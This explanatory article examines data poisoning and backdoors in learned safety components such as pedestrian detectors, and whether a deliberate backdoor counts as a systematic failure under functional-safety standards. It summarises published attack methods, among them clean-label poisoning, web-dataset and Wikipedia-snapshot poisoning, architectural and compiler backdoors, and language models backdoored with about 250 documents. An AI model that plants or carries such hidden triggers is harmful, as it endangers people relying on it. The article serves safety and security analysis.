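# Training data poisoning and backdoors as development faults in safety-related systems

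## Background: safety faults, security threats and components that learn from data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Its most troublesome result is a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works as it should. Engineers now put learned components (parts whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from written rules) into cars and industrial machines, where a wrong output can injure somebody. Safety engineers deal with mistakes and breakdowns in such systems, while security engineers deal with attackers. A backdoor introduced during development belongs partly to both fields, because it is built into the finished product like a design mistake but was put there deliberately.

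In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera films the road, a pedestrian detector finds the people in the images, and the car brakes without the driver if it is about to hit one of them. Several companies are involved in producing and using that detector. An outside firm supplies labelled images, which are photographs with a box drawn around each pedestrian. A public repository supplies a pretrained model, a network that another party has already trained and that only needs adapting. A cloud toolchain (rented computers and the frameworks, libraries and scripts that run on them) trains the detector. A brake-system supplier integrates it with the radar and the brakes, and a vehicle maker sells the car.

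Suppose that in a few hundred of the labelled images, a person is wearing a small yellow sticker and the box around them is missing. The detector learns this pattern. It still finds pedestrians in every test that the brake supplier and the vehicle maker run, because none of their test pictures contains the sticker. Two years after launch, a woman with a yellow sticker on her bag steps off the kerb, and the car does not brake. This could be a fault in the detector, of the kind a manufacturer is supposed to look for during development, or an attack on the car, carried out years earlier and from far away. It may be both, in which case two sets of rules apply.

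### What a backdoor does in a detector

The vanishing pedestrian resembles an attack already shown in the laboratory. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in two widely used object detectors, Faster-RCNN and YOLOv3, by altering a small portion of the training images and their labels. A detector both names and locates the objects in a picture, so an attacker can cause more kinds of error than in a plain image classifier. A trigger could make a person appear where there was nobody, turn an object near it into a person, turn every object in the picture into a person, or make a person near it disappear. The yellow sticker has the last of these effects. A phantom person is dangerous too, since a car that brakes hard for nobody on a motorway can cause a crash.

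The infected detectors scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary pictures. Chan and colleagues also trained an infected detector further on a second, clean dataset, and the backdoor survived, so anyone who downloads a pretrained model and adapts it may inherit a backdoor. Their attacked test sets were benchmark photographs with the trigger pasted in, so the scores are for a detector on its own, without radar, a driver or rain. They maintain that a similar physical pattern would also work. Research on detectors has since advanced, though it still lags behind research on classifiers, according to *DETOUR* (2026), a more recent attack paper. One attack in its survey, AnywhereDoor, can make objects vanish or change class with a single trigger placed anywhere in the picture.

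### From images to brakes

How does a detector like this come into being? Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the whole process for one. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and the team released it along with its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. (They add that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.)

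The team first fixed the conditions as a country road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and either one pedestrian or none. Scripts then ran 4,928 scenes with a pedestrian in the simulator, varying the figure, speed, angle and distance, and another 100 in which a plain shape such as a cone or sphere crossed the road. The simulator also recorded exactly which pixels belonged to the pedestrian, so nobody had to label the data by hand. The data came to roughly 185 GB, which the team split by figure into development, internal test and verification data. The child, the construction worker and the woman in business dress appear only in the verification data, which the developers never used.

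Training starts from a network with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. A program runs a batch of images through the network, measures how far the predicted boxes are from the labelled ones, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The developers trained SMIRK's network in batches of eight images, with ten passes through the data. They then chose a confidence threshold of 0.448, above which an output counts as a pedestrian, to keep false alarms on the development data within the level their requirements allowed. The result is a file of about 14 MB. Engineers from a company that had no part in building the model tested it on the verification data, and the team then tested the complete system in 38 scripted traffic scenarios, with random variations of each.

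When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, the system sends the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects impossible detections such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes. These checks are meant to prevent braking for pedestrians who aren't there. They run only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so they would not catch a backdoor that makes the detector miss one.

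SMIRK is a simpler case than the car with the yellow sticker because its developers made their own images and started without pretrained parameters. They still took the network design from one outside company and the code for the second network from another. Commercial developers often cannot do this much themselves. Most users lack the data and computing power, as Chan and colleagues point out, and so would like third parties to do the training, even for driving and medical diagnosis.

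Nobody in this process writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, doubt that anyone could. Safety standards assume that engineers specify a component completely and then check each refinement against the specification. With a learned component, the training set takes the specification's place, and it is always incomplete. A rule such as "less than nine feet tall" can filter out some false alarms, but people recognise pedestrians largely from examples, and the machine must do the same. Whoever chooses the examples therefore writes part of the specification, and in the running case the image firm chooses some of them.

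### Hazards, rates and discipline

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the car industry has its own standard, ISO 26262. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unaltered edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines the main terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A safety function is whatever a system does to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazardous event threatens. In the example, the safety function is the emergency braking.

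ISO 26262 defines hazards more narrowly. In the definition quoted by Salay and colleagues, a hazard must arise from malfunctioning behaviour, and the harm must be to persons. Some dangers involve no malfunction, such as when a working camera system misreads a scene nobody planned for. The automotive industry wrote a companion standard for these dangers, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), ISO 26262 handles design errors and random errors, while SOTIF also covers functions that cannot correctly comprehend the situation, including those built with machine learning.

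Engineers identify hazards through hazard analysis, usually in a workshop where they ask what could go wrong and how bad it would be. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. It might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when it should not, which is called ghost braking. They rated the missed pedestrian as very high in severity but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe but nearly uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. Ratings like these help determine an integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and ISO 26262 has automotive ones (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest. The level affects engineering decisions. For example, in a table on error handling that Salay and colleagues reproduce, independent parallel redundancy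 has no recommendation at ASIL A or B, is recommended at C and is strongly recommended at D.

In its training slides, IEC (2022) defines integrity as the probability that a safety-related system performs its safety function under the stated conditions for the stated time. Two kinds of failure can lower this probability. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, separates random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear, from systematic faults, which people introduce through errors in specification and design and which make the system fail under a particular combination of inputs or conditions.

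Because identical parts age independently, a manufacturer who has watched thousands of relays can estimate the rate λ at which they fail from wear. If the rate is constant, the chance that one relay fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. If λ is one in ten million per hour and a car drives for 8,000 hours, the chance that the relay fails during the car's life is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. With a second, independent relay that can do the same job, the chance of losing both is about 0.0008 squared, or roughly 1 in 1.6 million.

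Running the same program on two redundant channels doesn't protect against a mistake in that program, because both channels fail together when the triggering input arrives. A failure rate also means little for the program alone, since it fails every time the triggering condition arises and never otherwise. Field failure counts measure only how often that condition has come up so far. Engineers therefore guard against such mistakes during development, using written specifications, reviews, design rules, tests that trace back to requirements, and records of who changed what. Roughly, a systematic failure is one with a definite cause that goes away only when somebody changes the design, the process or the documentation. The exact wording of the definition is disputed, as is whether it covers a fault that somebody inserted on purpose. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, safety engineers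 worried mainly about random hardware failures before programmable systems arrived, and the emphasis moved to systematic failures as software took over safety functions.

Learned components complicate this a little because they have an error rate, which nobody expects to reach zero. SMIRK's requirements allowed the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Unlike the relay's number, this percentage does not reflect wear. A finished network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, but its measured miss rate depends on the mix of images in the test set and changes with that mix even when the component stays the same.

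### Assets and attackers

Security analysts, by contrast, start by asking who might want the system to go wrong. An asset is something worth protecting because its loss or alteration would do damage. For the braking system, the assets include the training images, the parameter file and the correctness of the braking decision. A threat is a way that someone's actions could harm an asset, and that person is the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its classes include poisoning, backdoors and attacks through the supply chain.

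The sorting is useful because the five parties in the running example give an attacker very different opportunities. An employee of the image firm can alter pictures and labels but may never see the network trained on them. Someone who uploads a model to the public repository controls all its parameters but doesn't know which car will use it. An intruder in the cloud toolchain might be able to alter both the training data and the parameters.

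Car companies organise this work in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the security counterpart of hazard analysis. Analysts rate each attack by its impact and its feasibility. For the yellow sticker, the impact is a death. They judge feasibility by how much skill, time, inside knowledge and access someone would need to get altered pictures into the delivery, past any checks the customer makes and through training, and then to have the sticker on the right bag at the right moment. They settle on a grade and decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it.

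A feasibility grade is not a failure rate, and Peter Bernard Ladkin argues in *The Notion of Security Risk* that security analysis should not use probabilities at all. An engineer can reasonably estimate how often a running system enters a bad state by itself, but not the probability that somebody has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. That probability can change overnight while the engineering stays the same. Ladkin proposes grading a vulnerability by how few barriers remain: whether anyone knows of it, whether an exploit exists, whether there is a way to get the exploit into the system, and whether it is already inside. On his scale, a detector with a backdoor in its parameters would leave the factory at the top grade, because only the trigger is still needed. This is one author's scheme, and plenty of security practice still uses likelihood, but the difficulty of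 estimating whether someone will attack does not depend on the scheme.

Ladkin also shows how an attack can invalidate safety figures that were sound when engineers calculated them. His example is a protective switch in a large building that runs on reprogrammable firmware and cuts the current when it detects a current leak. The safety analysis might accept that, based on experience, the switch malfunctions once a year. An intruder who gets in through the smart meter can make it malfunction every day, as often as the staff reset it, or remove the safety function by preventing the switch from ever cutting the current.

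### Why the label matters

Whether the sticker behaviour counts as a safety fault or a security threat determines, first of all, who handles it. A safety fault goes to the brake supplier's safety engineers. It inherits an ASIL from the hazard analysis, and with it the development methods of ISO 26262. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 of these methods for software alone. Someone signs off that the team applied them, and a development interface agreement, also part of ISO 26262, divides the safety work between customer and supplier. If the behaviour is classed as a threat, security staff enter it in the TARA and use access controls, digital signatures and monitoring. They have a separate sign-off, and a cybersecurity interface agreement sets out the division of work with suppliers.

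The questions investigators ask after an accident also depend on whether they see a safety fault or an attack. If they see a safety fault, they will want to know why the supplier's development process let it through. If they see an attack, they will ask who did it and whether the protection was reasonable for that kind of threat. The image firm could be bound by one agreement, both, or neither.

Safety and security specialists can also easily leave poisoning to each other. Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority and did not discuss it, because SOTIF explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks. That is reasonable for a demonstrator in a simulator, but none of the 34 pieces of evidence in their safety case had to deal with tampering. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about security, exclude flaws in design and implementation that cause failures without an adversary. A missing box around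 a pedestrian is therefore a security problem if somebody left it out deliberately and a safety problem if the annotator was tired, even though the image file looks the same in both cases.

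## How hidden behaviour is planted through data, pretrained models and tools

Leaving boxes out of the image firm's delivery is one way to plant the sticker behaviour in the detector. Whoever uploaded the pretrained model could also have built it into the parameters or the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections. An intruder in the cloud toolchain could have added it during training, or later, when a program converted the finished network to run on the car's chip. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) sorts backdoors by whether the attacker alters the training data, the weights (another name for the parameters) or the architecture. A tampered tool can alter any of the three.

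### Training towards two goals

Ordinary training has one goal, which is to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels, as with SMIRK's detector. Write L(f(x), y) for the loss, the gap between the output f(x) for an image x and its label y. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the images. Now suppose that a share p of the images contains a trigger t and a label y* that the attacker chose. The average splits into two parts:

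average loss = (1 − p) · [average of L(f(x), y) over the clean images] + p · [average of L(f(x + t), y*) over the triggered images]

For the yellow sticker, y* is an empty spot where the pedestrian's box should be. The engineers run their usual program and minimise both parts of the loss at once, without knowing that the second exists. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the objective as a clean loss plus a weighted trigger loss, where the weight sets the strength of the attack. Their attacker has some part in the training, but the image firm has none, so it can only change p, the fraction of images that carry the sticker. The trigger part then has a weight of p/(1 − p) relative to the clean part, or about 0.01 when one image in a hundred carries the sticker.

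Clean accuracy stays high because the two parts of the training loss cover different images. The first part covers clean images, and the second covers images with the sticker. If the network changes its answer only when the sticker is present, the second part shrinks and the first barely moves. A change that damages ordinary detections raises the first part, which has nearly all the weight, so training tends to undo it. But the network needs enough flexibility to learn both tasks (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*). Tests before delivery normally use clean images, so they measure only the first part.

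*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of backdoors, describes a hypothetical design in which one network reads the image, another watches for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the answer when the trigger is present. An attacker can't add a second network if the customer has fixed the design, but a single network with suitable parameters can do both jobs. The paper's tests on handwritten digits used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to produce the attacker's digit.

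Clean accuracy can still fall, as it did from 0.87 to 0.84 in Jean and Kuniyilh's test. But a customer can only detect such a loss by comparing the model with a clean one of the same design, which customers who buy their models seldom have. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the customer sets a target accuracy and accepts any model that meets it.

Cina and colleagues describe indiscriminate poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything, for instance by swapping the labels of dogs and parrots. It is easier to notice than a backdoor, and a customer who tests the model is likely to reject it. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on one input, such as one photograph of a dog, without affecting its other results. A backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger, so the attacker can use it on people whose photographs were not in the training data.

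### Poisoned examples with correct labels

A reviewer who opens one of the image firm's files will see a woman with no box around her. Mislabelled pictures look suspicious to anyone who checks them, so the method in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses pictures with correct labels. The attacker takes images of birds, alters them slightly so that the bird is harder to recognise, adds the trigger and keeps the label "bird". Because the bird is now a poor clue, the network comes to rely on the trigger, and later it will classify other things as birds when they carry it. In the formula, y* is now the true label of every poisoned image, and the harm occurs only when the trigger appears on something else.

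Researchers call these clean-label attacks, and they call attacks that change labels dirty-label attacks. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) judges clean-label attacks generally weaker because they need more poisoned images and succeed less often. But *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes a clean-label method with a high success rate at very small poisoning rates and with limited knowledge of the target. Another family of attacks alters an image so that its representation inside the network resembles that of the image the attacker wants misread. According to Cina and colleagues, this works only if the customer leaves the network's early, feature-extracting layers unchanged.

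*Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) reports a clean-label attack on a driving detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner that produces a cloud of points instead of a picture. Parsons and Li adjusted a ball-shaped cluster of 250 points until a stand-in detector reported a car wherever the cluster was. They then inserted the cluster next to real cars in 16 of 3,260 training scenes, so every label stayed correct. In practice, an attacker would attach an object to cars that data-collection vehicles are going to pass, and would not need access to the company.

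After training, the detector classified 63% of the pedestrians who carried the cluster as cars and missed the other 37%. A random ball of points, planted and placed in the same way, also stopped the detector from recognising any of the pedestrians, but it turned only 29% of them into cars. The careful design therefore explains the extra misclassifications, while some of the disappearances may come more from the stray points on top of a person than from anything the detector learned. The detector's score on clean scenes also fell by 6.1 points to 57.5, a large drop for an attack meant to be stealthy. These figures come from a single training run in which software added the points. Parsons and Li leave the physical test to future work.

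### How much poisoned data it takes

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker's examples are already in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could put them there. Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain name on the list expires, whoever buys it can choose which images later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is around 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined.

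Earlier work had shown that poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor, but the attacker in that work could also change the captions, which the buyer of a domain can't do. Carlini and colleagues also found a way to poison text from Wikipedia, a common training source. Volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but the program that takes the official snapshot visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit a page just before its turn, and the edit stays in the snapshot after volunteers have removed it from the site. The team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They warned the maintainers of all ten collections, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks.

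Carlini and colleagues measured poison as a percentage of the training data, as nearly everybody did. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university partners, tested whether a percentage is the right measure. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, as is usual, and some of the smaller ones got half or double that amount. The researchers trained each combination three times, for 72 models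 in total.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough in every size of model, even though the largest had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The models therefore learned the trigger behaviour even when p in the formula was close to zero.

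The amount of clean data probably matters little because, if the trigger phrase never occurs in that data, training on it does little to correct what the model has learned about the phrase. The number of times the phrase appears in training would then be what counts. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same training step. They offer a similar guess, that the model may need a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

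The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The team taught a model to answer harmful requests when it saw the trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. These results are for language models and simple behaviours, so 250 is not an estimate of how many poisoned pictures would make an image model miss a pedestrian. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives a realistic round of safety training, and further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

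By contrast, the power-grid attack that Jean and Kuniyilh tested in May 2026 requires extensive access. They simulated faults on a standard model of a distribution network with 123 connection points, and trained a system to report voltage faults. A second network, the trigger generator, made small changes to some of the normal training readings, which kept their "no fault" label. The trained system then classified fault readings as normal if they had passed through the same generator. The attack worked with 10% of the training data poisoned, which is a large share, and worked better with more. The attacker must also control some of the grid's devices, both during training and when the fault occurs, and may therefore have simpler ways to cause a blackout.

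A percentage can also mislead when the dataset is small. *State Backdoor* (2026) poisoned 10% of the training data for robot arms that open drawers and press buttons, but each task had only 100 recorded examples, so the attack used just ten bad recordings for each task. A company that pays a contractor to record a few hundred demonstrations learns more from the number of files someone has to alter than from the percentage.

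### Cars and robots in 2026

Robots provide the best evidence that some behaviour is much harder to plant than gibberish. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the aim was to make a robot arm drop its instructed task and instead reach for a particular object, grip it, lift it and set it down on a plate. Two earlier attacks usually failed at this when 1% of the demonstrations were poisoned, and the better one completed the attacker's task in an average of 15.5% of simulated trials. The robots nearly always went towards the trigger object but usually failed to complete the remaining steps. When clean and poisoned examples trained the same parameters, they pushed those parameters in opposing directions in 68% of comparisons, and the clean examples were far more numerous.

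Huang and colleagues raised the success rate to 78.2%, but they controlled more than the training data. They used the robot's own network to adjust the trigger's texture, size and position. They also controlled the adaptation step, where they kept clean and poisoned updates in separate sets of parameters and merged them at the end. In one simulated setting the full method succeeded 86.4% of the time. Using a single shared set of parameters lowered this to 68.8%, and using an unadjusted trigger lowered it to 20.4%. An outsider who can only add recordings to someone else's training data would have a success rate nearer the lower figures.

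The next experiment used a real robot arm on four tasks, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. The trigger was a blue cup on the table. In 80 trials with the cup present, the arm failed its instructed task 72 times, and in 46 trials it picked up the cup and put it on the white plate as the attacker intended. Without the cup, it completed its task in 48 of 80 trials, against 50 of 80 for an arm trained only on clean data, a gap that would be hard to notice.

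Researchers have moved from pasted-on patterns to ordinary things as backdoor triggers for road cameras. *DETOUR* uses a mug, shown in the training images from several angles and at different sizes and positions, so that the backdoor responds to a real mug at varying distances from a real camera. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks the part of a driving system that predicts how the scene ahead will develop. Its trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, and in the poisoned examples the rider is missing from the predicted future. The backdoor affected the car's planned path in 86.2% of cases with such a rider, compared with 24.6% with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle.

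The last two figures were controls, but they matter for safety. A backdoor triggered by an everyday object can also respond to similar objects, so it might hurt someone the attacker did not intend to harm.

### Pretrained models

An attacker who publishes a pretrained model doesn't need to get bad data past anyone's checks, because they run the training themselves. They choose how much weight the training gives to the trigger behaviour and decide when the model is good enough to upload. They don't control what the customer does next, which is usually to fine-tune the model on new data.

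Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a traffic-sign detector by altering its training data, a set of 8,612 American road images containing stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. On some stop signs they pasted an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, and relabelled the signs as speed limits. Each of the three resulting networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3% with the square, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower, against 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered images. However, the bomb network's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3%. The team also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

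The next experiment simulated a customer who downloads a backdoored network trained on American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. The customer keeps the early layers, which detect edges and shapes, and retrains the last three on clean Swedish images. The adapted network's accuracy on clean signs was 74.9%, against 72.7% for a network adapted from a clean one. When the signs carried the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, against 70.2% for the clean network on the same images.

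Much of the backdoor was therefore gone, leaving a loss of accuracy that is less useful to an attacker than a reliable wrong answer but still dangerous on a road. The 25% drop that people quote from this work comes from a strengthened version of the attack, in which the attacker multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before publishing the American network. The Swedish network's accuracy then fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs.

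Five years later, *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison, taking models trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuning them on Belgian ones. A backdoor planted with poisoned data faded slowly during fine-tuning, and one written directly into the finished weights disappeared after a single pass through the new data. The third kind survived because it was built into the network's architecture rather than its weights. The attacker had added a connection that carries the original image past most of the network to a late layer, together with a few fixed calculations that return zero unless a small black-and-white checkerboard appears in the image. When it does, they return a number large enough to outweigh everything else.

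Fine-tuning can't remove a backdoor built from calculations that have no weights, since it changes only weights. The backdoor still worked after the weights were wiped and the network was retrained from scratch on a different dataset, of faces, with accuracy on triggered images falling to chance. Because the attacker doesn't know what the later weights will be, they can make the network fail but can't easily choose which wrong answer it gives. The extra connection is visible in the design, and 37% of professional reviewers noticed one in a user study by Langford and colleagues, cited by Childress and colleagues.

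How much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore depends on how much the customer retrains, for how long and how the attacker built the backdoor. Part of the backdoor that Gu and colleagues planted survived the Swedish retraining, while the one that Bober-Irizar and colleagues planted with poisoned data slowly faded. In the simulated robot tests, 5,000 steps of clean training cut the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by five points. A brake supplier that adapts a downloaded network can't assume that its own training data will remove a backdoor, or that a backdoor would still work as intended.

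### Compromised tools

The programs used in training can plant a backdoor even when the data are clean, the developers start from random weights and the design is their own. A tampered training script could add the triggered examples itself, and it may not even need them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers planted a backdoor by changing only the order in which a model received clean data. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal such an attack, because the examples themselves are unaltered.

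Backdoors can also be added after training, when an export tool writes the network into a standard exchange format and a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular chip. ImpNet demonstrates a backdoor inserted by the compiler, which adds a check for a very specific pattern in the input and a branch that runs only if the pattern is there. Accuracy on clean inputs doesn't change. The training data, source code and weights contain no backdoor, so inspectors need to examine the compiled machine code. The computer scientist Ken Thompson demonstrated the same problem in ordinary software decades ago, with a compiler that put a hidden entrance into the programs it built.

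The network in the car's braking system may therefore differ from the one the engineers tested. If they test it on a workstation before compilation, the version they test won't contain a backdoor that the compiler adds.

People often confuse backdoored models with malicious model files. Some model file formats can contain program code that runs as soon as somebody opens the file, and an attacker can use that code to steal passwords or take over the computer. This is ordinary malware, and the network in the file may still detect pedestrians correctly. A backdoored model is harmless to open and may contain only numbers and legitimate operations, but it causes damage in the car when the trigger appears. Malware can be a first step towards a backdoor, though, because code running on the training computer can alter data, weights or tools.

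### Laboratory results and real cases

All the success rates above come from researchers who attacked their own models. Some of the tests were physical, such as those with the note on the stop sign and the robot arm, but many used benchmark images or simulators, and nobody was trying to stop the attacker.

Real cases have been of other kinds. Cina and colleagues count two as poisoning in practice. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels labelled as Jewish baby strollers to corrupt Google's image search. Neither case involved a trigger, and the results were plainly visible. Attackers have also reached the software supply chain. Childress and colleagues list the hijacking of a component of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, in December 2022, and models carrying malware on the public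 repository Hugging Face in February 2024.

The closest evidence of a backdoor in the wild comes from a scanner run by the security company Protect AI. By 2025 it had checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds across 51,700 models. Some warnings were for hidden branches of the architectural type, including one in a public model called SoccerTwos. Childress and colleagues treat these branches as suspicious rather than confirmed backdoors, because no public analysis has shown that anybody can trigger them.

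## Whether a deliberately inserted fault is a systematic failure

However it is planted, a backdoor can make the detector fail without any part of the car wearing out or breaking. The detector does what its parameters make it do, and it will do the same thing next time. Safety engineers call such failures systematic, but it isn't obvious that the word still applies when somebody caused the failure on purpose.

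Clause 3.6.6 of IEC 61508-4, the vocabulary part of the general functional safety standard, defines a systematic failure as a "failure, related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by modifying the design, the manufacturing process, the operational procedures, the documentation "or other relevant factors". *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces the clause with its four notes, none of which mentions intent.

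### Faults, errors and failures

Strictly speaking, a backdoor is a fault, not a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system stops delivering correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

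In the running example, the failure is the car driving on towards the woman with the yellow sticker. The error is her absence from the detector's list of pedestrians. The fault is the set of parameters that makes the sticker hide her. An investigator could also name an earlier cause as the fault, such as the missing boxes or the lack of any check on them, and the word "adjudged" allows this. The fault was dormant for two years and became active when she stepped off the kerb. If a second sensor had found her and the car had braked, the error would not have caused a failure.

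So the precise question is whether the failure that a backdoor causes is a systematic one.

### The definition applied to the yellow sticker

The deterministic link between the parameters and the failure is easy to show. If the detector misses the woman in a picture, it will normally miss her every time it processes that picture. This also holds for a backdoor that works on only some inputs. The lidar attack made the detector classify 63% of marked pedestrians as cars over a mix of scenes, but rerunning the same detector on any one scene would normally give the same result. According to Note 2 to the clause, an engineer can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause, which provides a practical test. Anyone who knew about the sticker could make the car fail to brake by putting one on a dummy and driving at it.

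The poisoned images are less tightly linked to the failure than the finished parameters are. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the images in random order, so the same poisoned images might plant a backdoor in one run and not in the next. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts that both systematic and random errors can occur during training. The clause needs only one "certain cause", and the finished parameters qualify even if someone denies, on these grounds, that the poisoned images do.

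The remedy for a backdoor also fits the definition of a systematic failure. Rebooting the braking computer, or swapping it for another of the same type, leaves the backdoor in place, and according to Note 1, maintenance without modification usually fails to remove the cause. Retraining on clean data is a modification. Arresting the attacker would leave the parameters unchanged, and the next passer-by with a yellow sticker would be in the same danger.

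Note 4 divides the failures of a safety-related system into random hardware failures and systematic failures, with no third class. A random hardware failure comes from degradation, or as Ladkin puts it, "your kit breaks". Nothing in the car has degraded, so the failure to brake must be systematic. Ladkin concludes that any failure of a safety-related system that isn't a random hardware failure is systematic, although he was explaining the word "random", not discussing sabotage.

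Note 3 does not exclude deliberate acts, though it seems to offer the strongest argument for excluding them. The causes it lists are all human errors, in the requirements, the hardware work or the software work, and a bribed annotator did what he intended. But these are only examples, so other causes can qualify. There is usually an ordinary human error as well, because somebody accepted the delivery without a check that would have caught the fault. Avižienis and colleagues count such omissions as human-made faults too.

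Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has two definitions of *systematic failure*. The 2014 entry repeats clause 3.6.6. The 2015 entry defines it as a failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use", with a cause that originates in the specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance. Poisoned data fit that list of origins, but "consistently" is harder to satisfy. A sticker that hides most but not all of its wearers does not meet the definition unless the analyst describes the conditions more finely, down to distance and light. Ladkin attributes the difference between the entries to two IEC committees with almost no members in common.

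The definitions in ISO 26262, the automotive standard, support the same conclusion. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of a software manual, defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail", and the 2018 edition of the standard describes a failure as the termination of an intended behaviour. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's glossary, defines systematic failure in nearly the same words as IEC 61508. The intended behaviour here is what the people who specified the brakes intended, even though the attacker intended the car to ignore the sticker.

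### Poisoned data as a corrupted specification

A condition is "abnormal" only relative to a norm, and the norm for learned components is awkward. Clause 9.2.1 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 replaces the specification with the training data, as Salay and colleagues did, together with the loss function. Clause 9.2.2 adds that new data meant to reduce one risk can interfere with how earlier data addressed another, and that the effects cannot be tested separately.

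One can argue that poisoning is an attack on the specification, because the training data serve as the specification, poisoning changes them, and Note 3 lists the safety requirements specification first among the places where causes of systematic failure arise. But if the poisoned images are the specification, a detector that ignores people with stickers meets its specification, and oddly there seems to be no failure.

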